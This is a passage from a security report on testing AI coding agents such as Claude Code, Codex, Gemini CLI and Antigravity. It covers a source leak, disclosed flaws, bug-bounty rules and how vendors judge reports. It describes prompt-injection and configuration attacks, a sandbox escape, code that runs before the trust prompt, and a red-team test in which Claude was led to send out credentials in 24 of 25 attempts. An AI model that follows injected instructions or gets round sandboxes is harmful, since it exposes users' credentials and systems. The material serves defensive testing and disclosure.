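In five of the six skill tests, an agent passes only if it uses a separate scanner, and it gets half a point if the model recognises the problem by itself. An agent without a scanner can therefore score at most 58.3%, which is what Claude Code scored. Its rise to 100% does not show that it stopped more malicious skills, although the scanner did keep their text away from the model.

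The suite is still a useful template for configuration tests. Gore planted unique strings to make the results clear, and recorded the version of each agent and the exact commit of most of the outside code. Configuration tests should also be easier to repeat. One of Gore's tests passed because the model happened to become suspicious, and the model did not behave the same way in similar tests.

### Reviews of Claude Code's exposed source

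On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, which let outsiders reconstruct the program's source code. Fortune (2026) reports that the release exposed around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak*, the files did not include the AI model.

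Security companies began reviewing the code within hours. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* reports that Claude Code failed to block some complex commands that users had prohibited, a flaw that Anthropic seems to have fixed in version 2.1.90. The source also contained a newer component that handled these commands correctly, but it was not active in public releases. A tester could have found the flaw without the source, but not the unused fix.

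Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* describes three more findings, which involve the scripts that supply login details, the lookup of installed programs and the launch of the user's editor. Phoenix reported them on the day of the exposure. On April 3, Anthropic closed the reports on login scripts and program lookup as informative, saying that the scripts worked as designed and that an attacker who could control the environment variable used in the lookup could already run code.

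Anthropic's first argument is reasonable when the user chose the script, since the setting exists to run a command. It is weaker for a headless run on a stranger's pull request, where the project's author may have chosen the script. But Phoenix's published test commands for the login scripts have the tester supply the script through a command-line option, so they show that Claude Code will run such a script but don't show that a pull request can deliver one.

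The second argument is too broad, because an environment variable can come from a project file or a build server's settings. A tester can check whether a project can set this particular variable early enough.

Phoenix confirmed that the login-script behaviour remained in version 2.1.91. It recommends giving Claude Code the API key directly instead of through a script and, on build servers, creating the settings from a trusted source at the start of each run instead of loading them from the project. It also proposes an option that would make a headless run accept only settings whose fingerprint the operator has approved.

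The exposure made code review easier but was not essential to it. Belt read the approval code of an older release, and Check Point and Sonar found their flaws by running the program.

### AI models as auditors

Phoenix also shows how AI models can speed up an audit. Its static analysis produced more than 100 possible flaws. Phoenix used a tool based on Claude Opus 4.5 to narrow them to eight worth testing, and used an OpenAI Codex model and Claude Opus 4.6 to develop and check the results. Three became CVEs. Phoenix noted that some of the generated text was valid in principle but did not fit how the program was built.

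The main difficulty is telling real flaws from ones that are only plausible. Phoenix ran Claude Code to find out which of the models' suggestions were right, and CORA similarly starts an agent to check the context sources a language model has listed. The matrix of harmless test projects can check configuration flaws in the same way. A model can suggest a setting that might run code, and a marker can show whether the code runs.

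Vendors are using models in this way too. OpenAI says its auditing tool, Codex Security, has cut false positives by more than half and findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90%. These are relative improvements, so they don't show what share of the remaining findings is wrong. Clinton says in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude had found and helped to fix more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software by February 2026. None of these figures measures how well a model finds configuration flaws in coding agents.

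### Retesting every version and looking for variants

Claude Code's version number rose by about 130 between late June and early December 2026. Nobody can test releases thoroughly by hand at that pace, so the test suite has to run automatically before each release. An outside organisation can also run it before allowing an update on its developers' machines.

The suite should include every flaw that the vendor has fixed, along with close variants. After fixing one setting, the vendor can try:

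- the same setting in every other file that the agent reads
- other settings that start a program at the same point
- other features that use the same code
- the same project in a headless run

Anthropic described such a pattern in May 2026. It said that three reports received between mid-2025 and January 2026 concerned code that ran before the user had consented, and that each fix delayed the project's settings until the user accepted the trust prompt. That count looks low, because Anthropic fixed at least four flaws of this kind in the last four months of 2025. Describing the pattern did not prevent another case. A month later, `git status` was again running before the prompt.

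Old flaws can also arrive with code from another company. Google based its Antigravity code editor on code it had licensed from Windsurf, another editor. In *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Rehberger found that Antigravity still had flaws he had reported to Windsurf in May 2025. A vendor that licenses or copies an agent should ask for the agent's past security reports and turn each one into a test.

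Mindgard's *Google Antigravity* describes a different flaw, found within 24 hours of the editor's launch. A trusted project could leave behind code that ran each time Antigravity started, even after the user had uninstalled and reinstalled the editor. Testers can check for this in a release test by trusting a test project, deleting it, reinstalling the agent and looking for the marker.

### What vendors publish about their own testing

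At Anthropic, several AI agents review each proposed code change, according to Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer. People still review the most critical code. Outside specialists test major launches, and automated scans attack the running software in a test environment. Before Anthropic relies on a new AI reviewer, people approve its comments, and the security team tries to slip malicious changes past it.

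Clinton reports that the share of code changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. He also says the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents at claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That estimate does not cover Claude Code. The article also does not mention tests of project settings or the trust prompt, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic runs anything like the 144 checks.

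In a February 2026 test, a researcher on Anthropic's internal attack team persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a malicious prompt. Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network and file access could reliably stop such an attack. The test is useful evidence about defences, but it did not examine how the harness loads settings.

Users have to check MCP servers themselves. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its directory against its listing criteria but says it does not audit the security of any MCP server.

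OpenAI publishes some of the Codex settings it uses for its own staff, including rules that allow common commands and block or require approval for dangerous ones. These rules don't show how OpenAI tests the harness. OpenAI (2026) has also opened a bounty programme for AI safety risks, but the announcement covers what outsiders may report and does not describe internal tests of project settings.

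Google has published a list of known issues in Antigravity. According to the developer Willison, the list includes data theft and code execution through prompt injection in the browser agent. With such a list, researchers can avoid reporting the same problem again, and users can see which risks remain.

### What bug bounties cover

A bug bounty pays outside researchers for reporting flaws, and its rules influence what they look for. Anthropic's policy of May 7, 2026 asks for a working demonstration and steps that others can repeat. Several of its rules affect configuration flaws:

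- Flaws with one underlying cause earn a single bounty.
- A report that leads only to a documentation change may earn $100.
- Reports about ways around Claude Code's command-approval prompt may count as duplicates of a repair project already under way.
- If a user lets Claude Code edit files automatically and other software then runs those files, Anthropic considers that the user's responsibility.

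The single bounty discourages researchers from splitting one flaw into many reports. It also gives them little reason to look for variants, so Anthropic has to look for those itself. The rule about automatic edits would probably exclude some attacks in which an agent rewrites an editor's settings.

Anthropic may close a report without a reward if it comes from an AI tool and hasn't been validated, which is sensible given how many suggestions Phoenix discarded. Anthropic also asks researchers not to disclose a flaw until it has given written confirmation, and promises to acknowledge reports within three business days.

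OpenAI has separate programmes for reports of safety risks and ordinary security flaws, though staff can move a report between them. SecurityWeek lists Codex among the products the safety programme covers. For that programme, a prompt injection attack must work at least half the time. A configuration flaw would usually meet that threshold easily, but it fits better in the security programme.

Google's AI bug bounty covers its coding agent Jules and pays up to $30,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. For Antigravity, Google still wants some reports that involve known issues. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) quotes Google's request for a report if the user has turned off automatic execution in the terminal. This gives testers a clear boundary, because code that runs with that setting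 off contradicts the user's choice.

### How vendors judge reports

Two vendors can judge nearly the same behaviour differently. Earlier versions of Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder in headless runs. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Novee found a way to exploit this and run commands on the host before the agent's sandbox started. The flaw received the maximum CVSS score of 10.0, and Google fixed it in version 0.39.1.

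According to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, Gemini CLI now needs explicit trust before it reads a project's settings in a headless run. Some build jobs stopped loading those settings until their owners updated the jobs. Anthropic told Phoenix that whoever starts a headless run is responsible for the trust decision. Google's rule is safer for pull requests, because a build job that nobody has reviewed for this risk does not load a stranger's settings by default.

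A bounty's scope can also hinder a fix. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in Codex's JavaScript environment that the initiative reported to OpenAI on February 24. OpenAI reproduced the behaviour by April 6, then rejected the report a week later as outside the scope of its bounty programme. Zero Day Initiative replied that it did not want a reward and asked when a fix would arrive. OpenAI said the flaw was not in the default version of the product.

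Zero Day Initiative published the flaw on April 28 without a fix and advised users to restrict their use of Codex. OpenAI may have had good reason to give a non-default feature low priority, but vendors should not decide whether users need a patch based on whether a report qualifies for payment. They could record the two decisions separately.

Researchers can reduce disputes by stating which rule the agent broke. A failed cell in the matrix already contains most of what a report needs: the vendor's rule, the expected result, the observed result, the version and a control. If the command ran only after the user accepted the prompt, the report should also say what the prompt left out. The vendor may still answer that the user consented. In Anthropic's data, users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The figure does not cover trust prompts, but it is a reason not to treat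 every approval as a careful decision.

### Advisories and disputed records

A good advisory lets users check whether they are affected and lets testers repeat the original test. GitLab's entry for CVE-2026-25724, another Claude Code flaw, lists 2.1.7 as the first fixed version, includes advice to install the latest release for people who update by hand, and credits the reporter. Once most users have updated, vendors could also publish a harmless test for each fixed flaw so that other vendors can try it on their own agents.

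Some records describe behaviour that may never be fixed. NVD's *CVE-2026-35022* marks Phoenix's finding about login scripts as disputed and lists no fixed version. OSV's *CVE-2026-35021* (2026) also marks the editor finding as disputed. The label means that somebody contests the record, but it doesn't show who is right.

The severity of the login-script finding depends on where Claude Code runs. VulnCheck scores it 9.3, while Phoenix scores it 7.8 in general and 9.9 on a build server. An organisation that runs Claude Code on outsiders' pull requests should treat the finding as urgent, even though Anthropic considers the behaviour intended. A developer who uses Claude Code interactively and sets the API key directly faces much less risk.
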